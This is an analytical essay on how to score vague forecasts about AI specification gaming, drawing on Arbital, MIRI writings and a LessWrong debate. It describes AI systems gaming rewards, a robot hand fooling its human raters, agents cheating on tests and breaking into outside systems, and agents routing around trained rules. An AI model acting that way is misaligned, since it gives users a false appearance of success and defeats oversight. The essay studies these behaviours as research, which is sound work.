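# Scoring vague optimistic and pessimistic forecasts about AI specification gaming

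## What was forecast and why the results are disputed

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated goal, test or reward while defeating what its designers intended. People did it long before computers existed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples: King Midas, who wished that whatever he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, and the student who copies a classmate's homework because the teacher rewards right answers. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for about two decades over how much of this behaviour to expect from AI systems. Pessimists, as the term is used here, expected it to be severe and hard to remove, while optimists expected it to be minor or fixable. Most gave no date or probability, so in December 2026 both camps can look at the evidence and conclude that they were right.

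The best-known early example is a boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned to play the video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. This is a form of trial and error that adjusts a program towards actions that earn more of a numerical reward, in this case the game's score. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for getting round it, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

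The learning algorithm had worked as it should, but the task people had set it was flawed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same ingenuity can be welcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol, and nobody called that a loophole. They add that they know of no objective way to separate the good surprises from the bad ones, which makes forecasts harder to grade. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when it scores highly on the evaluation and the model's developers or users did not intend it. Anyone can check the score, but a person has to state what was intended, preferably before the result comes in.

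Many writers call specification gaming "reward hacking", though usage varies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) treats reward hacking as a close relative of specification gaming, with the emphasis on exploiting a reward signal or a means of evaluation, such as the software that runs a program's tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some authors use the term only for behavior during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training. The most convenient convention is to call gaming "reward hacking" when it aims at a training reward or a score, as the boat's did. An email assistant that empties an inbox by deleting every message has gamed its instruction, but no score was involved. The difference can decide how a forecast is graded. If a forecaster wrote that "reward hacking" would persist and meant only during training, the behavior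 of a finished product can't show whether the forecast was right.

### Two hypotheses about advanced systems

There are documented cases of AI systems gaming their tasks. The pessimists made the stronger claim that this behaviour would be hard to get rid of, and they based it on two hypotheses about why. Both have pages on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want).

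In *Edge instantiation*, a page last edited in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that for most goals we might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution will be so extreme that people would find it weird or deny that it was a solution at all. As a mild example, if you search a booking site for the cheapest flight to Rome, the top result may leave at four in the morning and include a night on an airport bench, because you specified only the price. Yudkowsky credits the mechanism to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI whose goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible, and which would make them microscopic because tiny faces allow the largest number.

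The companion hypothesis, from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is that a system barred from one unwanted solution may well move to the most similar one that the ban doesn't cover. Similarly, a child forbidden to use a tablet after eight o'clock might switch to a phone.

Arbital describes this as a cycle. A system has a goal U₁, and the option X₁ scores highest on it. The programmers dislike X₁, so they add a penalty P₁, and the goal becomes U₂ = U₁ + P₁. The system's behaviour now looks acceptable. As the system grows more capable, it gains new options, and the one that scores highest on U₂, X₂, closely resembles X₁ but differs just enough to escape P₁. In Arbital's example, an AI with the goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. After a ban on heroin it switches to cocaine, and after further bans it switches to an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin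 voluntarily.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that an option similar to the forbidden one would serve it too. The setting must be too complex for anyone to list all the similar options, which is true of pharmacology but not of noughts and crosses. And the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Arbital adds that people behave the same way when a law bans a profitable practice and they expect no penalty for following only its letter.

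Yudkowsky's example of a cauldron illustrates how the two ideas reinforce each other. A system told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its goal gives more credit for more water. Its makers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it stays within the limit and builds helpers that do the flooding. They try again with a goal that gives full marks for four buckets and no credit for more. The system still keeps refilling the cauldron, because doing so raises the probability that it is full from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

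Yudkowsky claims that the problem will matter in practice and survive most simple fixes, but does not call it unsolvable. The claim concerns advanced agents, which search a larger range of options than people can. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be much less severe in weaker systems, and a system may appear to work well until new options come within its reach. Both the pessimist and the optimist therefore expected a quiet period with weak systems. Three of the headings on the page have the placeholder "insert probability bar" beneath them, with no number given.

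### What each side expected

Pessimists expected that any goal people wrote down or trained into a system would leave out things people care about, and that more capable systems would find more of the gaps. They expected each patch to hold only until the system's abilities grew. In a May 2024 note to his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky insists that the difficulty was always how much one would have to get the AI to want, not whether a very capable AI could understand human values.

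Optimists expected systems that learn from human language and judgement to pick up the unstated parts of a request, much as a competent employee does. On this view, loopholes are engineering faults that will occur, and developers will fix them with better data and more feedback.

Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts can differ less than they seem to. In a discussion on Arbital's page about unblocked strategies, a commenter named Paul explains a habit of saying "I don't expect X to be a problem" because any design that suffers from X would be hopeless for many other reasons, and sensible people would build something else. Paul wonders whether there is any real disagreement. The page's author admits to "having trouble isolating a background proposition on which we could more sharply disagree". If they had been asked in a survey whether the problem was serious, they might have given opposite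 answers while expecting much the same events.

Two developments gave both camps evidence to cite. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The raters have to recognise a good answer, but nobody has to specify what makes it good. In its account of the boat, OpenAI had already suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. But models can game this feedback too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that human evaluators were meant to reward for grasping an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping.

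The other development is the agent. Since chatbots became common, the word has come to mean a model that takes many steps with tools, such as running code, to complete a task. Often an automatic test decides whether the agent has succeeded, and no person reads the work. Arbital's term "advanced agent" refers to something much more capable, and people dispute whether the agents of 2026 are advanced enough to test the old hypotheses.

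### Five things a forecast needs

Grading a forecast requires an event, the systems it covers, a threshold, a date and a probability. The first four determine what would count as the forecast coming true. Metaculus, a website where people make and compare predictions, has similar requirements in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*: defined terms, exact units, an explicit time period, and criteria that leave little room for argument afterwards. The guidelines also recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitively if the event happened. One of their examples of a question that has difficulty passing is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", since nobody has said how to tell one AI goal from another. The forecaster has to supply the probability.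 Without it, someone who was barely leaning one way gets the same credit as someone who was certain.

Here is what happens to two sentences that sum up a great deal of the debate.

| Element | "AI will find loopholes" | "AI will understand what we mean" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A loophole could be any gap between a task's wording and its purpose, and a clever shortcut that the user likes might count too | "Understand" could mean describing the user's intention correctly, or acting on it |
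| Systems | Could be a game-playing program, a chatbot or a machine far beyond human ability | Could be the best model available, or every model that people use |
| Threshold | Once is enough, or it must happen in some share of tasks | Everyday requests are enough, or the hard and high-stakes ones count as well |
| Date | None, so a well-behaved system can never prove it wrong | None, so any failure can wait for the next model |
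| Probability | "Will" could stand for 60 per cent or 99 | "Will" again, with the same range |

If "AI will find loopholes" means only that some systems will sometimes do so, it had come true by 2016, when an AI playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by April 2020, so a pessimist who made this forecast in 2021 deserves no credit for it. If it means that capable systems will game most of what people ask of them, the forecast is bold, and ordinary experience with chatbots counts against it.

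The forecast "AI will understand what we mean" is hard to score mostly because "understand" is ambiguous. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while they refer to it in their written reasoning. Such a model has understood the instruction in one sense, but a user who wanted working code and got a trick that passes the tests may not agree that it understood what they meant.

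### The puzzle

Both camps have good evidence. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading chat model, generally did what its user intended rather than what the user had literally asked. He took this as a sign that part of the alignment problem was easier than Yudkowsky and colleagues had suggested. Three years later Rogero, writing for Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed agents that had cheated on tests and others that broke into outside systems in July 2026, apparently also to cheat on tests. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that newer models still show the old failures and can make them worse. Rogero also cites research by the AI company Anthropic that partly supports each camp, in which RLHF removed misbehaviour from casual chats but not from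 more complex tasks.

To settle the dispute fairly, a grader has to interpret the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, because a person who sees the outcomes first can nearly always find a reading of an old sentence to suit them. The grader first collects the forecasts and records who said what and when, then decides what each vague claim committed the forecaster to, and then chooses the evidence that counts as an outcome. After that, the grader can turn words such as "likely" into probabilities and compute a score. Explanations that forecasters offered once the evidence was in should be judged separately. A worked scorecard for both camps brings these results together, and its gaps suggest how to write forecasts that can be settled, which leaves the question of how much even a fair score can show.

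## Collecting the forecasts and recording what they said

The grader should start by writing a search rule, before checking how any forecast turned out. The rule specifies which books and sites to search, which years and search terms to use, and whether to include comments and footnotes. Every statement that matches goes into the record, including dull ones and ones that embarrass the grader's own side.

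Anyone who grades these forecasts in 2026 has already heard about agents that cheat on tests, so nobody can collect them without some knowledge of what happened. The next best option is to divide the work among three people. One writes and publishes the selection rule, another runs the search, and the third classifies the passages without seeing who wrote them. Publishing the rejected passages also helps, because readers can then check whether they are disproportionately optimistic or pessimistic.

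A search for "specification gaming" finds few of the older texts because they use other terms for the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about "perverse instantiation" and Yudkowsky about "edge instantiation". Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* is mostly about "value identification", the problem of picking out good outcomes for an AI to pursue.

Titles are also a poor guide. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* (2023), users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gave feedback on the site. Most wrote about voting, new features and the large number of posts on AI. But there was also a complaint that people who worry about AI rarely make checkable predictions, which started a long argument about whether the pessimists' forecasts had failed. Several of the statements recorded below come from that argument, and a search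 limited to articles about specification gaming would have missed them all.

### The trouble with memorable quotations

Widely quoted forecasts are the easiest to collect, but relying on them can bias a forecaster's score. Suppose a writer made ten forecasts and seven came true. If people repeat only the three failures because they are funnier, a collector who relies on famous quotations will score the writer at zero out of three. The bias can also raise a score, since someone who made a hundred wild guesses may be remembered for the only one that came true.

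The pessimists' memorable lines about specification gaming tend to be stories, such as the overflowing cauldron. A record built from them would suggest that the pessimists mainly forecast stupid, literal-minded machines. For example, people quote the 2017 talk about the cauldron by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, but Barnett also found a line in Soares's 2016 paper on value learning that states his position more directly: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

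Paraphrases cause a similar problem, sometimes within minutes. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter wrote, "I expect AI to look pretty great until it explodes." Someone replied by attacking the idea that "anything can happen before the explosion", and another reader objected that the commenter hadn't said this. The objection was fair, because the original sentence would have been wrong if AI had looked terrible for years before any disaster, whereas no history could contradict the paraphrase.

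The record should contain the operative words, which are the few that would have to be false for the forecast to fail. It should also include the surrounding sentences, because they often contain hedges and conditions.

### Versions, dates and names

A grader should use the earliest version of each text. Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2007 and added the note at the top in May 2024, seven months after Barnett cited the essay in his post of 5 October 2023. The note correctly says that the essay's central example isn't literally about an AI, but anyone who opens the page today reads this explanation before the 2007 text. The grader should record the original wording and the later explanation separately, with a date on each. The same applies to Barnett's post, which opens with a warning he added later about how not to read it.

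Small edits can matter as well. Pablo, in *Perverse instantiation*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, first defined Bostrom's term as a type of "AI failure mode" in which an AI satisfies its goals in ways its programmers did not intend. A later version has "malignant AI failure mode". OpenAI's boat, which circled a lagoon in a video game, easily fits the first definition, but it is hard to call behavior in a video game malignant. Both versions are paraphrases, so a grader who wants to hold Bostrom to a particular word has to take it from his own account, on pages 120 to 122 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

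Forecasts are easy to attribute to the wrong person. A footnote to Barnett's post quotes a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky repeats someone else's line, that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and adds "Well said." The line would be a useful entry because language models now handle English so well, but it should be recorded as one Yudkowsky endorsed.

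Saved copies of forum threads sometimes lose the commenters' names. A grader can often work out who wrote a comment from what the writer says about their own research, but should label the attribution as inferred until someone checks it against the original page. For example, one commenter wrote that "edge instantiation isn't a big problem" and described using "shard theory", an account of how training gives a system its values, to design a way of steering a language model by altering its internal activity. That fits Alex Turner, who worked on both.

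Some forecasts were private when people made them. Another participant in the thread recalls that by 2017 he expected RLHF to work pretty well with language models. He says discussions inside OpenAI reflected this, "though not clearly in my public writing". The details fit Paul Christiano, who worked there on training AI systems from human feedback. His memory may be accurate, but outsiders can't check it, so the forecast should be dated 2023, when the public could first read it. Otherwise people could improve their records by reporting accurate private forecasts after the outcome was known.

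It also helps to record who each text was written for. A researcher in the thread advised against reading too much into old conference papers, because authors couldn't always state their real reasons for doing the work. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted it rejected because its motivation was the safety of human-level AI, and the reviewer didn't believe in human-level AI.

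### Forecasts, arguments and illustrations

The grader has to decide what kind of statement each recorded passage is. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so later events can prove it wrong. An argument gives reasons why one thing would follow from another, and its reasoning can be wrong even if events turn out as its author hoped. An illustration is an imagined case that makes an idea easier to grasp, so it isn't wrong just because the imagined events never happened.

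The 2007 essay contains more than one kind of statement. In Yudkowsky's story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of her and ask it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. You then add a condition that the building must not explode, and she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

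The Outcome Pump is imaginary and the story about it is an illustration, so nothing that happens to real AI systems could show that it was a bad forecast. Yudkowsky draws the more general conclusion that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He reasons that a wish can come true in too many ways for anyone to rule out the bad ones individually, so the only safe "genie" is one that shares all your standards of judgement. To turn this sweeping argument into a forecast about AI, a grader would have to add that future AI systems will resemble the genie in the relevant respects.

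Stuart Russell's remark in a 2014 discussion on the website Edge is also an argument, though a more modest one. He wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

For example, suppose scheduling software minimises delivery times and its formula has no term for drivers' rest. If each skipped break saves a minute, the best schedule under that formula has no breaks. If breaks make no difference to delivery times, removing them doesn't improve the schedule, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". This applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot optimises an objective in the same way, and we can't determine that from the mathematics.

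Bostrom's term is harder to classify. Someone can define a kind of failure without predicting how often it will occur. But Bostrom uses the term in a larger case about superintelligence, so it belongs with the arguments.

Arbital's claim that edge instantiation will survive most simple fixes in advanced agents comes closer to a forecast, because programmers could in principle try those fixes and find the claim wrong. But the forecast is conditional on advanced agents arriving. It gives no date for that, and it can be neither right nor wrong until they do.

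In a 2017 talk, Soares retells the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He then comments, "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic." Barnett also quotes the surrounding passage, which helps because in it Soares asks why a generally intelligent system running Mickey's program would overfill the cauldron. His first answer is that the objective leaves out other things Mickey cares about.

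The scene is an illustration, but by saying "I claim", Soares commits himself to some resemblance between it and real systems. He doesn't say how close the resemblance is or how often it would appear. Whoever keeps the record can file the passage under illustrations, note the words "I claim", and leave their exact meaning for the next stage of grading.

A grader can mistake a statement for a forecast because it contains a date or a number. In the LessWrong thread, Barnett asks readers to suppose that someone builds a household robot "in 2024-2029" that cleans a room without breaking anything. He is describing a hypothetical robot and asking how people would react to it, but a quick search for dated forecasts would pick up the passage.

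### What the optimists committed to

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* contains one of the clearest forecasts on either side. Barnett writes that he doesn't "expect near-future AIs will fail dramatically" on the cauldron task or on others that work in the same way. He wrote this about seven months after GPT-4's release. He also thought that GPT-4 was probably on a path towards an adequate solution to value identification, and he helped graders by defining "adequate" as about as good as humans.

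In the LessWrong thread, Barnett says that in 2019 he thought a great deal of research might be needed before a model could do what its user intended, avoid harmful side effects and handle unexpected ethical dilemmas sensibly. By 2023 he judged that simple RLHF with a careful supervisor was "basically sufficient" for all of this. That judgement is about models that already existed, so it doesn't belong among the forecasts.

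Two other remarks of his do. He expected the behaviour of the next multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, to be mostly well aligned with what people want. He also thought the method behind the assistants of 2023 seemed to scale well, "perhaps all the way to human level or slightly beyond it", but he explicitly declined to claim that it would work for superintelligence.

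Turner's remark about edge instantiation is a bracketed comment on a longer claim, although it sounds like a flat denial of the pessimists' hypothesis. The longer claim is that large language models, "to first order", generalise in the way an ordinary person would expect after seeing how they behaved in training. He adds that the reward model, which stands in for human raters during RLHF, doesn't have to be perfect or even very good. Turner presents these claims as parts of his general model of how AI systems learn, and he says they offer testable predictions. But the bracketed remark is worded as a premise in the present tense, so the record lists it as an argument.

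In his comment, Turner gives a probability of at least 50 per cent that transformative AI systems will grow naturally out of language models, with some added software around them. A careless collector might attach that probability to how serious edge instantiation will be, for which Turner gives no figure.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" appeared in the same period, and a reply to it was on LessWrong by 6 December 2023. People often cite the essay by its title, which conveys optimism but is too vague to score as a forecast. "Easy" has no threshold, "AI" could mean any system, and the present tense leaves it unclear whether the claim is about today's models or all future ones. A grader should instead look in the essay for sentences about what will happen.

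### Forecasts that fit neither camp

Some people in the thread thought the optimists were right about chatbots but wrong about what would come later. Barnett asked one of these commenters to predict when RLHF would break down, in terms specific enough to check in two to ten years. He added that "at superintelligence" would be a disappointing answer. The commenter replied, "I expect it to happen for highly situationally aware, highly agentic opaque systems." A situationally aware system has a good deal of accurate information about itself and its circumstances. The commenter rated GPT-4 as opaque, not very agentic and probably medium in situational awareness.

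This answer describes a kind of system and gives no date, so Barnett didn't quite get what he asked for. But the commenter also predicted what the failure would look like, which few others did. He did not expect a system to foolishly follow the letter of a request, saying, "That would be stupid. It's not stupid." He suspected that people could still find examples of ChatGPT taking requests too literally, but that these were too rare to make it a bad chatbot. If an advanced agent took a request in a crudely literal way, that would therefore count against his forecast, though a hasty collector might record it as a success for the pessimists.

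Another commenter labelled a statement "my prediction" outright, which is a rare courtesy to graders. He expected developers to build agents with long-term goals and also to train rules into them, such as asking the user before a large purchase. The goal-seeking parts of such an agent, he predicted, "will basically route around any deontological constraints that are trained in". ("Deontological" here means that the constraint is a rule about how to act, whatever the consequences.)

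His example is an extremely persuasive assistant that always asks permission, as its rules require. If it can choose among a thousand ways of asking, it will choose the one most likely to get permission, so the rule no longer protects anyone. He thought people would mostly not see this until systems were very capable. He warned that early signs would be hard to distinguish from better planning.

In the comment that seems to be Christiano's, the writer said that around 2018 and 2019 he expected long-horizon reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the outcome of a long series of actions, to use most of the computing power in training. He thought this would make models much more capable and also harder to align. By 2023 it had played a much smaller part than he expected. He acknowledged the mistake and said he now thought alignment would be easier than he had believed. But he was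 "still scared" of reinforcement learning and thought it "very plausible it will become more important in the future".

Somebody later asked him to revisit this in light of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The questioner suggested that he might have been less wrong than he had thought a year earlier. The record needs separate entries for his original expectation, his correction and anything he said afterwards, because keeping only his latest view would lose this history.

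His comment is also the only one of these texts with both explicit probabilities and a deadline. In the autumn of 2018 he gave a 7.5 per cent chance that reinforcement learning on short tasks would produce transformative AI by 2028. He gave another 7.5 per cent chance that such training could produce smart enough models by then, but that engineering problems would hold them up for five to ten more years. Both forecasts are about how soon AI will transform the world, and neither covers how often it will game its tasks.

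Christiano also discussed what evidence might appear in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). Most of the talk describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely, in which AI systems are already running factories, warehouses and data centres before anything goes wrong. "Most likely" compares this route only with other catastrophes, so it doesn't indicate how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Later he makes a forecast that is easier to use, saying that if "this sort of phenomenon is real", there is "a very good chance of getting like fairly compelling demonstrations in a lab", along with some failures outside it.

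### The record

In the table below, quotation marks show an author's own words, and a dash means the passage gives nothing for that column. The event has to be read from the wording, and the last four columns cover the other elements of a forecast. The attributions to Turner, Christiano and Barnett in the LessWrong thread are inferred. Those to Barnett are based on how closely the comments match his post.

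| Text and date | Kind | Wording | Systems | Threshold | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Argument | "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" | Powerful genies | Every lesser wish is unsafe | – | – |
| Bostrom, 2014, as paraphrased by Pablo | Argument | An AI satisfies its goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions | Superintelligence | – | – | – |
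| Russell, 2014 | Argument | "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" | Systems that optimise an incomplete objective | "often" | – | – |
| Arbital, 2016 (paraphrase) | Forecast | Edge instantiation will survive most simple fixes | Advanced agents | Most simple fixes | – | – |
| Soares, 2017, quoted by Barnett | Illustration | "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic" | Generally intelligent systems | – | – | – |
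| Turner, LessWrong thread, 2023 | Argument | "edge instantiation isn't a big problem" | Large language models | "big" | – | – |
| Barnett, October 2023 | Forecast | Near-future AIs won't "fail dramatically" on tasks like the cauldron | Near-future AIs | "dramatically" | "near-future" | "don't expect" |
| Barnett, LessWrong thread, 2023 | Forecast | Models will be "fairly well aligned to what we want" | Multimodal models | "fairly well" | "near-term" | "expect" |
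| Barnett, LessWrong thread, 2023 | Forecast | The method scales "perhaps all the way to human level or slightly beyond it" | Assistants trained with RLHF | "well" | – | "perhaps" |
| Commenter on RLHF, LessWrong thread, 2023 | Forecast | RLHF will break down, and not through stupid literalism | "highly situationally aware, highly agentic opaque systems" | – | – | "expect" |
| Commenter on rules, LessWrong thread, 2023 | Forecast | Agents "will basically route around" the rules trained into them | Very capable agents with long-term goals | "any" such rule | – | – |
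| Christiano, LessWrong thread, 2023 | Forecast | Reinforcement learning "will become more important" | – | "more important" | – | "very plausible" |
| Christiano, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, 2023 | Forecast | Researchers will get "demonstrations in a lab" | – | "fairly compelling" | – | "very good chance" |

Of the 52 cells in the last four columns, 23 are empty, including 11 of the 13 deadlines and seven of the 13 probabilities. A cell counts as filled even if it contains only a vague word such as "often" or "near-term". No forecast has a date for its deadline or a number for its probability.

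The optimists look a little better than the pessimists here, mainly because Barnett's forecast about the cauldron has an entry in every column. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because it is much easier to forecast that a problem will stay small after watching a model avoid it. The five pessimist texts date from between 2007 and 2017, before anyone had used a modern chatbot, and the optimist texts all date from 2023, when the optimists could already see how GPT-4 behaved.

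A better comparison would need optimists who wrote before 2020. Barnett said in the thread that he could hardly find anyone from that period who had explicitly predicted that such problems would be trivial in systems up to human level. Another participant pointed to an old comment on a proposal to stop household robots from breaking vases. The commenter thought the method would help with such robots but would probably stop helping at some point before superintelligence. Barnett and the other participant disagreed about how much this comment proved, but a systematic search might find more like it.

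The search should also go beyond these forums, where optimists were mostly answering pessimists in the pessimists' vocabulary. Well-known sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun would be natural candidates. A grader would need a dated passage from them on whether AI systems will exploit gaps in their instructions, because general doubts that AI is dangerous would leave most of the row blank.

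## Deciding what a vague claim committed its author to

A vague sentence usually supports several forecasts, some of which may come true while others fail. The strict reading is the most demanding one that the original wording supports, and the charitable reading is the one most favourable to the author. People tend to read their opponents strictly and themselves charitably, so a grader should write down the whole range of readings before looking at any results.

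A dispute that began in October 2023 shows how hard it can be to decide what a vague claim committed its author to. Barnett argued that GPT-4 should lead people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to see alignment as easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that he had misunderstood their old arguments. All four knew the texts well, but a later reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* wrote that the discussion "essentially failed to make progress".

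### Understanding, specifying and caring

Much of the difficulty came from three claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose you ask a gardener to tidy your garden while you're away, and he cuts down your old roses. He may not have known that you liked them, which is a failure of understanding. He may have been following a written contract in which you forgot to mention the roses, which is a failure of specification. Or he may have known that you loved them and cut them down because it was quicker, which means he didn't care.

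The corresponding claims about AI are:

- An AI would fail to understand human values, so it couldn't predict what people would approve of.
- People could not specify those values in a usable form, such as a function that takes any outcome and returns a number for how good it is.
- An AI would not care about human values, even if it understood them.

GPT-4's sensible answers to everyday moral questions are strong evidence against the first claim, and some people in 2023 concluded that MIRI had been wrong. Barnett thought that conclusion was unfair, because MIRI had never predicted a failure of understanding. He also accepted that GPT-4's answers didn't show that it cared about human values, and his own argument was about the second claim.

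### Why Barnett thought GPT-4 mattered

MIRI's writers sometimes called the second problem "value identification", or "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". Barnett distinguishes this from an AI merely understanding our values, since such an AI might lie about them or stay silent. Solving value identification would give us a function that we could consult about any outcome and build into another system.

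Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function. You can describe an outcome to it in words and ask whether the outcome is good, and its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected later models to do this well enough to serve as an "adequate" statement of human values. Someone would still have to get an AI to pursue what the function recommended.

Barnett cites several of MIRI's texts to show that it had considered this part hard. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asks why we should expect alignment to be difficult and answers with a story about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). Arbital's page on value identification lists the complexity of human values as a central difficulty. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple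 tasks". In his 2017 talk about the cauldron, Soares separates working out the right objective from making a system pursue it, and says critical work remains on both.

These texts show that MIRI thought specification was a real problem, but they don't all describe the same problem. In the technical agenda, MIRI pointed out that nobody can write a rule that identifies cats in pictures, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples. It suggested that an AI might learn human values in a similar way. Nobody wrote GPT-4's moral judgement by hand, so GPT-4 can't refute the claim that people are unable to write their values down by hand.

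GPT-4 is better evidence about learning from examples. A passage on Arbital's page about the nearest unblocked strategy comes fairly close to a forecast about this. According to the passage, if people give an AI labelled examples of what they don't mean, the examples would be "unlikely to cover and stabilize all the dimensions" of what could go wrong. Developers trained GPT-4 partly on human ratings, and it seems to have picked up a great deal that no rater labelled. That counts against the passage if the test is everyday requests, but GPT-4 is much weaker evidence if the test is every strategy open to a far more capable system.

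### What MIRI's writers replied

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said MIRI had always been concerned with an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. In his view, human values are complicated, so there is a lot to get into an AI's preferences, and nobody knows a reliable way to get anything into them at all. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. You might need ball bearings if such a machine were possible, but better ones shouldn't make you much more hopeful of building it.

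Soares pointed to the abstract of his 2016 paper on value learning, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also objected to Barnett's account of specification. In his view, knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre is easy. The hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning goals that would still be good if an extremely powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. He didn't think a person's answers to moral dilemmas contained enough information for that.

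Bensinger went through the quotations individually. He pointed out that the AI in Yudkowsky's 2016 story speaks good English and asks the programmers whether it may inject people with heroin, so the story can hardly be about a machine that fails to understand language. He read Soares's line about "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human" in context, and took Soares to be imagining programmers who look inside an AI, find the part that represents a person's preferences and connect it to the AI's own goals. This is much harder than asking a chatbot for its opinion. The paper also says explicitly that software that understands natural language might still act on a mistaken version of what its programmers wanted.

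This is good evidence that MIRI never forecast a failure of understanding, particularly because the 2016 paper was written before GPT-4 gave anyone a reason to defend MIRI. It is weaker evidence of what MIRI forecast about specification. Barnett replied to all three that they were refuting a claim he hadn't made.

Bensinger also conceded, in a passage Barnett quotes in a footnote, that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general scientific ability, "so this is an update to some of our models of AI". Barnett suspects that this mistake explains why MIRI thought specification would be so hard. If fluent language arrives only just before human-level AI, there isn't time to use it to explain what we want. Yudkowsky also said that he hadn't expected GPT-4, so he hadn't phrased his explanations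 to prevent people from misreading them after it appeared.

Some of the confusion was MIRI's fault. Bensinger said its use of "value specification" had probably been "needlessly confusing". His early essay on a genie that "knows but doesn't care" was confusing too. Its title sounds like a statement of the third claim, but Barnett noticed that the genie cares a great deal about the objective its programmers gave it, just not about what they meant. Bensinger mostly agreed with this reading and said the essay, which he wrote before he worked at MIRI, wasn't the best evidence of MIRI's views.

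### Would a good answer make an AI care?

Part of the disagreement was about the world rather than what old texts meant. If GPT-4 can state our values, making an AI care about them may become much simpler, because we could tell the AI to pursue whatever GPT-4 approves of. That instruction is short even though human values are complicated.

One critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Other participants thought this was a bad analogy because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

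Another participant argued that the length of the instruction is the wrong thing to measure, because all goals, including bad ones, become easier to express in terms of an AI's model of the world as that model improves. For this participant, the important question is whether training favours the goal we want over other goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. On this view, GPT-4 could make good goals much easier to express without making an AI any more likely to adopt them.

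Yudkowsky objected that nobody can put a function into an AI directly. The function has to exist in some physical form, such as a person who presses a button to approve each outcome. An AI that wanted the button pressed might drug the person or build a robot to press it. Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He argued that evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that people could use other AI tools to help check a system's work.

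Barnett and Soares disagreed less about GPT-4 itself. Barnett claimed that it could pick out what is worth pursuing nearly as well as ordinary people can. In the same comment, he asked Soares to name something that humans could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares said he didn't think they disagreed about how GPT-4 compared with ordinary people. He didn't think ordinary people could pick out goals worth pursuing directly, in a form fit for a superintelligence.

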